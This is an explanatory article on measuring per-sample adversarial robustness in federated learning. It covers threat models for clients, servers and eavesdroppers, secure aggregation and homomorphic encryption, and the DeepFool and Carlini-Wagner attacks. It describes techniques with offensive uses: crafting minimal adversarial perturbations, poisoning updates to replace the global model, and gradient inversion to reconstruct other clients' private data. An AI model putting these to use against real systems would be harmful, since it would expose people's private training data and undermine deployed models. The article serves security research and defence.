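# Measuring the adversarial robustness of individual samples in federated learning when the attacker is an insider

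## Federated learning and the robustness of a single sample

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains on its own records and sends a model update to a server, which combines the updates into a global model and sends that model back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) surveys both cross-device learning, with up to ten billion phones or sensors, and cross-silo learning, in which typically 2 to 100 organisations train a model together. Hospitals, for example, may want a better diagnostic model but be unable to pool their patients'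 records.

Adversarial robustness concerns how a model behaves when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Image classifiers often change their prediction after an alteration too small for a person to notice. Some images need a larger alteration than others, so robustness varies from sample to sample within the same model. Anyone who holds the model's parameters can search for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction for a given sample, and its size measures the sample's robustness. In federated learning, the parties that can run this search include insiders, namely the clients and the server.

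### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds parameters $w_t$, selects a random fraction of the $K$ clients, and broadcasts $w_t$ to them. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ samples. It splits them into small batches and, for each batch $b$, takes one step of gradient descent,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

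where $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, and $\eta$ is the step size. After a fixed number of passes over its data the client uploads the parameters it has reached, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average,

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k,$$

with $n$ the total number of samples, and the next round begins from $w_{t+1}$. McMahan and colleagues print the sum over all $K$ clients. When only some clients take part, restricting both the sum and $n$ to the participants keeps the weights adding up to one.

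For example, suppose the model has two weights and a constant. Client A, with 300 samples, uploads weights (2, 5) and constant −6. Client B, with 100 samples, uploads weights (6, 1) and constant −2. A's upload counts for three quarters of the average and B's for one quarter, so the global model has weights (3, 4) and constant −5.

The average of two neural networks can be a bad network. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters. When the two networks started from the same parameters and trained on separate sets of 600 images, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. The broadcast at the start of each round provides that common starting point.

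Averaging is easiest when client data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each client's data resemble a random draw from the whole pool. Real client data are usually non-IID, because a phone holds what its owner types and photographs. To test a severe case, McMahan and colleagues sorted the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by digit. They cut the sorted images into 200 blocks and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. A small convolutional network trained with five local passes and batches of ten reached 99% test accuracy after 20 rounds on shuffled data and after 229 rounds on the sorted data.

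Besides class proportions, Avent and colleagues list other ways in which clients can differ: the inputs (people write the same word with different strokes), the appearance of things with the same label (parked cars are covered in snow only in some regions), the label people give the same input, and the amount of data per client. They note that most experiments with artificial non-IID data vary the class proportions, so the results may not carry over to the other kinds of difference.

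### Adversarial examples, norms and poisoning

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie, and moving an input across it changes the prediction.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although the original label still fits. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the term to work by Szegedy and colleagues around 2014. Researchers had been fooling spam filters since 2004, but the early work did not look for the smallest alteration that would succeed. An attack that searches for this minimum can be used to measure a sample's robustness.

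"Smallest" requires a way of measuring size, and researchers mostly use norms. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The same perturbation can be small in one norm and large in the other. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image. Shifting every one of them by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. According to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the usual reference budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, so this perturbation exactly meets the L-infinity budget but is more than three times the L2 budget.

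An evasion attack alters an input at prediction time and leaves the trained model unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data or the model updates during training, so the trained model behaves differently. A client in federated learning can change either one, since it controls its own data and the update it uploads. The two attacks affect the measurement of a sample's robustness differently, because an evasion attacker looks for the shortest path across a fixed decision boundary, while a poisoning attacker can move the boundary and so change every sample's distance to it.

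### Boundary distance and robust accuracy

The boundary distance of a sample is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

$$r(x) = \inf\{\|z\| : x+z \in \mathcal{X},\ \hat{y}(x+z) \neq \hat{y}(x)\},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of valid inputs. The condition on $\mathcal{X}$ matters for images, because a perturbation that pushes a pixel below 0 or above 1 does not yield an image.

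The definition compares predictions with each other and does not use the true label, so it needs a convention for samples the model already gets wrong. Two are in use. Scionis and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer, so a misclassified sample has a distance of zero. Wu and Yu keep the distance but give it a minus sign, and call the signed value the margin. They describe a negative margin as the change needed to correct the prediction. This is true with two classes, but with more, the nearest boundary may lead from one wrong class into another, and correcting the prediction can require a larger change.

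Robust accuracy summarises a whole dataset. At a budget $\varepsilon$ it is the share of samples that the model classifies correctly and whose boundary distance exceeds $\varepsilon$:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ r(x_i) > \varepsilon\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, $y_i$ is the true label of sample $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At budget zero the formula gives ordinary accuracy, except for samples exactly on the boundary. A misclassified sample counts as a failure at every budget under either convention.

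A single budget thus gives one point, and varying $\varepsilon$ gives a curve, which Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* as the way to look at robustness as a whole. The entire curve can be computed from the per-sample distances by sorting the samples by distance and sweeping a threshold through the list, as Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The distances cannot be recovered from robust accuracy at one budget, which only reflects whether each sample's distance is above or below that budget. For deep networks, the distances are estimated by an attack's search rather than computed from a formula. These estimates are never below the true distances, so a curve drawn from them lies on or above the true curve.

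Measuring robustness at a single attack budget can hide changes in how classifiers rank. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked five CIFAR-10 classifiers at three L-infinity budgets, all within the range that researchers ordinarily use for this dataset. One classifier was trained adversarially, meaning that adversarial examples were added to its training data, and another was trained with a loss designed for robustness. At 1/255, the adversarially trained classifier had the higher robust accuracy, 62% against 57%. The order was reversed at 4/255, where it had 32% against 43%, and the gap was wider at 8/255, with 8% against 27%. The problem persists with better models. Scionis and colleagues found in 2026 that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking as the budget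 varied.

The same distance also means different things on different datasets. Risse and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance between the closest images of different classes and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. A boundary distance of 0.1 is modest on MNIST, but on the traffic signs it exceeds the gap between some images of different classes.

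### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a linear classifier with two classes the boundary distance has an exact formula. Take the global model from the toy round above. It computes the score $w \cdot x + b$ with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. To reach the boundary this change must cancel the score, and Hölder's inequality limits how much change a perturbation of given size can produce. Risse and colleagues derive from this

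$$r(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

For L2 distances, the divisor is the L2 norm of $w$, $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. For L-infinity distances, it is the sum of the absolute weights, $3 + 4 = 7$. The table applies the formula to three samples whose true class is positive. Its last two columns give the L2 distances of the same samples on the models that clients A and B uploaded before averaging.

| Sample | Score | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | L2 on A's model | L2 on B's model |
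|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 20 | 4.0 | 2.86 | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | misclassified | 1.64 |

For the sample (1, 1), the shortest L2 perturbation points directly opposite the weight vector. Subtracting (0.24, 0.32) moves the sample to (0.76, 0.68), where the score is exactly zero, and any further step in that direction flips the prediction. The shortest L-infinity perturbation changes each coordinate by 2/7.

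The global model classifies all three samples correctly. At an L2 budget of 0.3, two of them have a distance above the budget, so robust accuracy is 2/3. At 0.5, only (3, 4) does, so robust accuracy is 1/3. The full curve is a step function: 1 below 0.2, then 2/3 up to 0.4, then 1/3 up to 4.0, and 0 from there on. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, robust accuracy is 1/3 instead of 2/3, so a budget is meaningless without its norm. For a linear classifier, the two curves differ only by a constant scaling of the budget, and the samples keep their order. Neither is guaranteed for non-linear classifiers, where a sample that looks robust in one norm may not be robust in another.

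The client columns show that client A's model misclassifies (2, 0), while the point's distance from the boundary is 1.64 on client B's model and 0.2 on the global model. For (3, 4), the distance is larger on the global model than on either client's model, so averaging the parameters does not average the distances. A boundary distance therefore depends on both the sample and the model, and a client that measures it on its own locally trained model can get a quite different answer from one that measures it on the global model.

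### Averages and fragile samples

Reducing a list of distances to one number can hide fragile samples. Carlini and colleagues suggest the mean or the median for attacks that search without a fixed budget. In the linear example the mean L2 distance is about 1.53, yet two of the three samples flip at less than a third of that. Moving the third sample to a distance of 8 would raise the mean to 2.87 without making the other two any safer. The median, 0.4, is more representative here, but it would not change if (2, 0) moved right up to the boundary.

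Wu and Yu distinguish a dataset's minimum margin, the smallest signed distance of any sample from the decision boundary, from its average margin, the mean unsigned distance. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. During training, the minimum margin rose towards the largest value any linear classifier can reach on those images. The average margin dropped steeply in the first few passes and kept falling even after the training error reached zero. The worst-placed samples moved away from the boundary while most of the others moved towards it. Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern, though Wu and Yu could only approximate their margins.

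They conclude that the average is the better indicator of robustness. This has some merit because the minimum depends on one sample, and a single misclassified image makes it negative whatever the rest of the data look like. But their MNIST results do not fully support the conclusion. A convolutional network with standard training had an average margin of 1.01, and the same network with a penalty that limits how fast its outputs can change had 1.34. Under an L2 attack with budget 0.5, the second network had slightly higher robust accuracy, 97.2% against 96.0%. At budget 2.0, its robust accuracy was only 27.0%, against 87.5% for the network with the smaller average margin.

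Those last figures are inconsistent. If 87.5% of the samples had distances above 2.0, the average over all samples would be at least 1.75, but Wu and Yu report 1.01. The margin approximation must be too low, or the attack must have missed some perturbations, or both. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about margins themselves, though checking an average against a point on the curve is an easy way to catch a faulty measurement.

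Non-IID data is a further reason to keep the individual distances, because one client may hold all the fragile samples. For example, 100 clients might have equally many samples, all correctly classified, with a distance of 1.0 for every sample at 99 clients and 0.1 for every sample at the last. The mean distance over all samples would be 0.99 and robust accuracy at budget 0.5 would be 99%, but robust accuracy for the last client would be zero.

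## What clients, servers and eavesdroppers can see

A party needs a sample and the model's parameters to measure the sample's boundary distance. From the parameters it can compute how each logit responds to a small change in each input value, and this gradient guides the search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. In papers on federated learning, though, "gradient" mostly means the derivative of the training loss with respect to the parameters, which clients compute and send to the server in some form. A party can measure boundary distances without seeing another party's training gradients, so hiding those gradients does not necessarily prevent the measurement.

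A party without labels can measure how far samples lie from the model's decision boundary, but it cannot tell which samples the model misclassifies, so it cannot compute robust accuracy.

### One round, message by message

The server first selects the clients for the round. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual number at hundreds to thousands of devices in cross-device learning and 5 to 10 organisations in cross-silo learning. The server then broadcasts the current parameters $w_t$, so every selected client holds the complete global model. Clients that were not selected keep the last version they received. An eavesdropper who taps a single unencrypted link to a selected client also obtains the complete current model.

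The client and server exchange no messages during local training. The client sees its own samples and labels and every intermediate state of its parameters. The server later sees only the parameters from the start and end of training. Zhao and colleagues point out that this gives the server less information than a record of every step would.

Each client then uploads its trained parameters, or their difference from $w_t$, along with its number of samples. Without further protection, the server can read every upload separately. The other clients see none of them, but a client that has both $w_t$ and the next broadcast, $w_{t+1}$, can subtract $w_t$ from $w_{t+1}$ to get the combined update of all participants, as Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*.

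A client can also remove its own contribution from the global model. In the toy round of the previous section, client A's upload made up three quarters of the average. If A subtracts that share from the global model and multiplies the remainder by four, it recovers client B's model, with weights (6, 1) and constant −2. With more than two participants, the same calculation gives only the weighted average of the other clients' models.

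The table shows what each party holds when nobody encrypts anything.

| Party | Global model | Other clients' updates | Samples and labels | Earlier global models | Samples it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Yes | Only combined | Its own | Those it received and kept | Its own |
| Colluding clients | Yes | Only combined, without the group's share | The group's | Any that a member kept | The group's |
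| Server | Yes | Each one separately | None from clients | All | Public data, its own data, reconstructions |
| Eavesdropper | Yes | Those on the links it taps | None | Those it intercepted | Public data, its own data, reconstructions |

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in their survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, and state that the server has access to neither training nor test data. This is true of the clients' data, but nothing in the protocol stops the server's operator from using its own test set.

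### Who counts as an insider

Lyu and colleagues count the server and the participants as insiders. Their outsiders are eavesdroppers on the communication channel and people who use the finished model as a service. *An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes internal adversaries from external eavesdroppers. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and includes compromised gateways among the internal adversaries. A gateway is an intermediate machine that passes on or pools the updates of several devices.

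The measurement depends on what a party knows rather than on whether it is a client, server or eavesdropper. An eavesdropper who intercepts a broadcast has the same parameters as the clients and would compute the same boundary distance for the same sample. It may have to work out how the parameters fit together (the architecture), which clients know because they train the model. It also lacks the clients' samples and cannot influence training by submitting its own update. It does not need those samples for an evasion attack on an input it supplies itself.

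Sources disagree more about what users of the finished model can see. In the threat model of *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026), an external attacker sends queries and receives class probabilities, but never sees the parameters. Raj and colleagues write that end users have access to the final trained model. The two descriptions fit different kinds of deployment. An online service returns only predictions, while an app that runs the model on a phone has to store the parameters there. Encapsulation in the app or shielded hardware may still keep the phone's owner from reading them.

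### Clients

An honest-but-curious client is in the best position to measure the robustness of individual samples. It receives the model during normal training and already has labelled samples. It can run the attack on its own machine without sending anything, so the server receives no message that could reveal the attack. Lyu and colleagues conclude that broadcasting the global model gives any malicious participant white-box access to it, and that federated learning therefore needs extra protection against white-box evasion attacks.

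A client needs to receive the model only once to measure a sample's robustness. Attacks on other clients' privacy often need more than one broadcast, and Lyu and colleagues note that most such attacks assume the server selects the attacker in many rounds, which is plausible for a handful of businesses but not for one phone among millions. Suppose the server picks 10% of the clients at random in each round and sends the model only to them. A given client has a 1% chance of taking part in two particular consecutive rounds, as it must to compare successive models, but over 100 rounds it is almost certain to receive the model at least once. That copy may be out of date by the end of training, however, so robustness measured on it may differ from robustness on the final model.

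A malicious client receives the same messages but can send anything. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) explains how it could exploit the subtraction described above. Near the end of training, updates change little between rounds, so the other clients' combined update from the last round is a good estimate of their next one. The malicious client can then craft an upload that cancels this estimate and replaces the global model with one it has chosen.

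*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attacker called the maliciously curious client, which manipulates its updates to reconstruct other clients' training data. It works alone and knows the architecture, the global parameters, the number of clients and the batch size, but has no access to other clients' data or updates. If the server excludes it, it may rejoin under a new identity.

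The attack builds on gradient inversion. The attacker starts with random images $\hat{x}$ and labels $\hat{y}$, computes the training gradient they would produce on the known model, and adjusts them until this gradient is close to the observed one, $g$:

$$\min_{\hat{x},\hat{y}} \left\| \nabla_w \ell(w; \hat{x}, \hat{y}) - g \right\|^2.$$

A server can take $g$ from a single client's upload, but a client has only the combined value $(w_t - w_{t+1})/\eta$, so it must reconstruct the images of all clients at once and guess how the server combines their updates. Yue and colleagues let the attacker try several aggregation rules. They also generate the candidate images with a pretrained autoencoder, a network that turns short codes into images. The attacker then uploads a harmful update, such as its gradient with the sign reversed. This slows training, and a poorly trained model's gradients reveal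 more about the data.

Yue and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. In the first round, without poisoning, the root-mean-square error per pixel was as low as 0.29 on MNIST and 0.33 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.41 and 0.43 for an earlier inversion method. Poisoning reduced the error slightly. After ten rounds, a backdoor attack, which trains the model to react to a hidden pattern, lowered the error on MNIST from 0.291 to 0.278 with one method of setting the initial parameters and from 0.277 to 0.247 with another. Poisoning affected the model's accuracy much more. In the main comparison of poisoning methods, final test accuracy on MNIST was 81.4% when the attacker only listened, 57.3% with the backdoor and 48.1% with reversed gradients. A server that checks accuracy would detect the problem, even if it could not identify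 the client responsible.

Yue and colleagues also found that defences can help this attacker. Some aggregation rules that discard suspicious updates made reconstruction easier, because they left fewer clients in the average or slowed training. Noise that clients added to their updates also made reconstruction easier in the first 20 rounds.

These reconstructions are too rough for measuring boundary distances. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an error of 0.29 per pixel puts the reconstruction at an L2 distance of about 8 from the original. The boundary distances of two images can differ by as much as the distance between the images, so an estimate made from the reconstruction could be off by about 8. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is several times the average margin of about 1 that Wu and Yu reported for their MNIST networks. A reconstruction may therefore show which digit a client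 holds without giving a usable estimate of that image's robustness.

Colluding clients can pool their samples and stored models, and subtract the whole group's contribution from the average. If all clients but one collude, they recover the last one's update exactly, as client A did with client B's. Clients can also collude with the server. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Next-Generation Underground Mine Safety* (2025) considers an aggregating server that colludes with some participants to learn the others' local models or bias the global model in the group's favour.

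### Servers

An honest-but-curious server holds more models than any other party. It has the global model from every round and, if uploads are unprotected, every client's local model. Lyu and colleagues write that honest-but-curious adversaries can observe only the global model's parameters, but this describes a client better than a server that receives unprotected uploads. Such a server can measure the same sample on each client's model and compare the results, as in the toy example with clients A and B.

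The server does not have the clients' samples. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies video surveillance by several agencies, assumes that the server observes model updates but has no direct access to client data, labels or local training. The server can instead measure distances for public samples, and these measurements are as valid as a client's. How informative they are about the clients' own samples depends on how similar the public data are to the clients' data, and close similarity is doubtful when clients hold non-IID data.

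The server can also attempt gradient inversion, and it is more likely to succeed than a client because it can work on one client's upload at a time. Lyu and colleagues report that an attack called Deep Leakage from Gradients accurately recovered the images and texts used to compute a gradient. With an accurate enough reconstruction, the server could measure a private sample's robustness almost as well as its owner could. Inversion is harder under federated averaging than when clients share the gradient of a single batch, because each upload combines the effects of several training steps.

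A malicious server can also change the model's parameters or architecture so that the clients' updates leak more. Because it decides which model each client receives, it can send one client a different model from the rest. That client can then follow every step of a measurement correctly and still obtain distances for a model that nobody else uses.

Yue and colleagues argue that it is often unrealistic to assume a fully compromised server, because operators usually run servers in controlled environments and such attacks can be detectable. This argument also supports their choice to study clients. Dang and colleagues write that the server may be trusted, honest-but-curious or partly compromised, depending on the deployment.

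### Three kinds of encryption

Transport encryption, such as the TLS protocol that secures websites, protects messages between two machines from eavesdroppers. The client and server can still read everything they receive, because they decrypt it. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues assume that all links between clients and the server are encrypted this way. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes attackers who collect weights, biases and gradients by placing themselves between two communicating devices or by bus snooping, which is reading the signals that pass between hardware components. These attacks work especially well on unencrypted communication. Transport encryption may not stop someone who can read signals inside the receiving machine, because the message is decrypted there.

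Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' uploads but no single upload. One method uses random masks that cancel in the sum. In the toy round, A multiplies its first weight by its 300 samples and gets 600, and B multiplies its first weight by its 100 samples and also gets 600. The two clients agree on a mask, say 7,000, and keep it secret from the server. A adds the mask and sends 7,600, while B subtracts it and sends −6,400. The server adds the two messages to get 1,200, then divides by 400 samples to get the correct average, 3. Practical protocols must also handle clients that drop out halfway and leave masks uncancelled.

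The sum of the uploads is still visible, and so is the model the server computes from it. Lyu and colleagues describe a protocol that hides honest clients' uploads within a large sum even if the server colludes with some participants. The masks do not protect the broadcast, however, and Yang and colleagues criticise earlier schemes based on secret sharing because anyone who intercepts the transmitted data can also obtain the aggregated result. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from inspecting individual uploads for signs of poisoning, which makes malicious clients somewhat harder to detect.

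Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so a server can average uploads it cannot read. How this changes the table depends on who holds the key. In *BlindFL*, a system by Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues (2025), the server handles only encrypted parameters and the clients decrypt the global model. A separate key distributor issues new keys in every round and releases the private key only after all clients have uploaded, because a client that already had the key could intercept and decrypt another client's upload. In Yang and colleagues' system, the server instead decrypts the combined update with the clients' help and sends each client the new model encrypted under a separate key. Even if the server colludes with all but two of the clients, it learns only the sum of those two clients' updates.

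| Protection | Client sees | Server sees | Eavesdropper sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Global model | Global model, every update | Global model, updates on tapped links |
| Transport encryption | Global model | Global model, every update | No readable parameters |
| Secure aggregation alone | Global model | Global model, combined update | Global model, masked updates |
| Homomorphic encryption, clients hold the key | Global model | Encrypted parameters | Encrypted parameters |
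| Homomorphic encryption, server decrypts the combined update | Global model | Global model, combined update | Encrypted parameters |

The client's column is the same in every row because a client needs a readable model to train it. Gronberg and colleagues observe that when encryption uses a single shared key, malicious clients get around it by working from the decrypted global model. Yue and colleagues leave cryptographic defences out of their experiments for the same reason. In the fourth row, the server cannot measure any boundary distance by itself, but one colluding client could give it the model.

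Homomorphic encryption also makes data larger and computation slower. With Paillier encryption, an older scheme, an encrypted number typically takes up at least 2,048 bits instead of the usual 32 or 64, and Lyu and colleagues put additions at 100 to 1,000 times slower. In 2020 they doubted that homomorphic encryption would suit large-scale federated learning. Later designs reduce this overhead. Yang and colleagues pack many gradient values into one number before encrypting it, and clients in *BlindFL* upload only part of their model in each round, though they still receive the whole global model.

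A system can keep the shared parameters from clients only by changing the training method. Lyu and colleagues describe Federated Model Distillation, in which each client keeps its own model and shares only its predictions on a public set of unlabelled samples. Personalised federated learning can also prevent a client from having another client's exact model.

### Which assumptions are realistic

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that research on poisoning often gives the attacker more access than a real client would have. They consider it well grounded to assume that someone who controls a client knows the global model and that client's data. They reject the assumption that the attacker also sees the honest clients' current updates, because using them would mean waiting for the slowest client before computing its own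 update, and it might then miss the deadline for the round. They also reject the assumption that attackers can take part whenever they like. If the server selects 10% of clients at random, a given client has a 0.001% chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row. Their study covers poisoning in cross-device systems, but a client that measures its own samples needs only the access they accept as realistic.

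The server's access to individual updates is less certain. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms and found that five of the nine from industry do not use secure aggregation. Three of those five list homomorphic encryption, which could also hide individual updates from the server. Chen and colleagues class the other two, from Google and Microsoft, as simulators rather than frameworks for real deployment. The comparison covers what platforms support, but an operator may leave a supported protection switched off.

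Twelve of the 14 platforms list differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what the model reveals about any one person's data. The noise changes the global model, but clients still receive the parameters of the model actually in use, so the boundary distances they measure on it are the relevant ones.

What an eavesdropper can see depends largely on the devices. Dang and colleagues describe sensors and other small machines with weak hardware isolation and few security updates, some of which an attacker can physically reach. They also describe gateways as attractive targets because many devices send their updates through them. If encryption ends at the gateway, an attacker who compromises it can read the global model sent to the devices and the updates they send back.

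## The case for measuring on the shared model with white-box attacks

One view is that a defender should measure robustness against an attacker who knows all the parameters of the shared global model, because clients hold that model. The defender runs white-box attacks on it and estimates each sample's distance to the decision boundary as the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

In federated learning, the broadcast of the shared model makes it hard to defend the assumption that attackers are black-box and can only send queries, though Lyu and colleagues accept that this assumption may be more natural for a centrally trained model. Experimental work also often assumes that the attacker has the model. *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker complete access to the global classifier stored on the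 clients. *Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chang, Laridi and colleagues, 2022) supposes that someone has obtained a copy of the trained model.

The main argument for this choice is that the boundary distance limits every evasion attacker, including those without the model. If a sample's distance is 0.5, no attacker can change its prediction with a perturbation of 0.4, whether they hold the parameters, train a surrogate or send a million queries. Attackers without the model usually need more than 0.5 because they do not know the shortest direction. A measurement made with a surrogate does not apply to every attacker, because it depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and the defender cannot know how good a surrogate the attacker will build.

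This argument is about the true distance, but an attack gives an estimate that is equal to or larger than it. A defender therefore has good reason to use the strongest attacks available. These attacks need gradients, which any client can compute.

The boundary distance measures the worst case, not how likely an attack is. An insider who knows the shortest perturbation for an image still has to get the altered image to the deployed model. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) also justifies the white-box assumption on the grounds that it covers the worst case.

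### DeepFool

For a two-class linear classifier, dividing the score by the norm of the weights gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends this idea to neural networks. Its attack replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current input, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the prediction changes.

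Let $f_k(x)$ be the logit of class $k$ and $\hat{y}$ the class that the model predicts for the original sample. At the current point $x_i$, the attack computes two quantities for every other class $k$:

$$g_k = f_{\hat{y}}(x_i) - f_k(x_i), \qquad v_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{y}}(x_i).$$

The first is the logit gap. The second is the gradient difference, and its norm is the rate at which the gap closes per unit of L2 distance in the best direction. Under the linear approximation, the boundary with class $k$ lies at distance $g_k / \|v_k\|_2$. The attack picks the class $l$ with the smallest distance and moves to

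$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{g_l}{\|v_l\|_2^2}\, v_l.$$

Suppose a sample has two rival classes. Class A's logit is 2.0 below the predicted class's and its gradient difference has norm 4, so its boundary is at an estimated distance of 2.0/4 = 0.5. Class B's logit is 1.2 below, but its gradient difference has norm 1.5, which gives 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. Class A's boundary is nearer although its logit gap is larger, so DeepFool takes a step of length 0.5 towards it. Ranking samples by their logit gaps alone would miss the effect of the gradient norm.

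Real networks are nonlinear, so the first step may stop short of the boundary. If class A still trails by 0.3 at the new point and the gradient difference there has norm 3, the second step has length 0.1. The total perturbation is then at most 0.6, and exactly 0.6 if both steps point the same way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the perturbation by 1.02 to push the sample across the boundary, which raises an estimate of 0.6 to 0.612.

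For L-infinity distances, the attack divides each gap by the sum of the absolute values in $v_k$ and changes every coordinate by the same amount. The published algorithm doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so anyone using it for images has to clip the result and check the prediction again.

In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool needed fewer than three iterations. They warn that it is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, its perturbations averaged 0.20 times the norm of the image, compared with 0.25 for an older optimisation method. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while the older method took more than four seconds.

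They also compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adds or subtracts the same amount $\varepsilon$ at every input value, whichever raises the loss. The corresponding average for FGSM was 1.0, five times DeepFool's. Part of this gap arose because they used one $\varepsilon$ for all FGSM images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, when most images would have needed less. Still, the choice of attack affected their conclusions about training. When they retrained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, FGSM exaggerated the effect and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass that DeepFool detected.

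### Carlini and Wagner's attack

DeepFool stops at the first boundary it crosses. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead search for a perturbation that is both small and successful. Misclassification is an awkward constraint for an optimiser, so they turn it into a second term in the objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big(f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x'),\ 0\Big).$$

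The first term penalises large perturbations. The second is the logit gap between class $y$ and the highest-scoring other class, and it drops to zero once that class's logit reaches that of $y$. The constant $c$ sets their relative weight. This version is untargeted, meaning it accepts any wrong class, whereas each run in the original experiments targeted one chosen class.

In the worked example, the constant $c$ determines whether the attack reaches the boundary with class A. Moving a distance $s$ straight towards A reduces the gap from 2.0 to $2 - 4s$. While the gap is positive, the attack minimises $s^2 + c(2 - 4s)$, which is smallest at $s = 2c$. With $c = 0.1$, the attack stops at 0.2, short of the boundary at 0.5. It reaches the boundary when $c$ is at least 0.25. For class B, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.07, more than four times as high.

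The right constant therefore varies from sample to sample. Rony and colleagues found best values between $2^{-11}$ and $2^5$ on MNIST, a range of more than 60,000 to one. Carlini and Wagner explain that when the constant is too large, the first steps reduce the gap as fast as possible and ignore the size of the perturbation, so the search can settle on a poor solution.

They find the constant by binary search, trying 20 values of $c$ and running 10,000 optimisation steps for each. The smallest constant that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes an open-source attack library, gives pseudo-code for this search. The program stores the closest adversarial example so far and replaces it only when a new value of $c$ produces a closer one, so a bad value late in the search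 doesn't worsen the result.

The attack keeps pixels valid by a change of variable. Instead of optimising $\delta$ directly, it optimises $w$ and sets

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1),$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Because gradient descent can get stuck, Carlini and Wagner also recommend starting from several random points near the image.

The choice of the second term matters more than these details. In their tests of seven candidates, the best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. They attribute this to the gradient of cross-entropy, which is tiny around a confidently classified image and grows enormously near the boundary, so no single constant suits the whole search.

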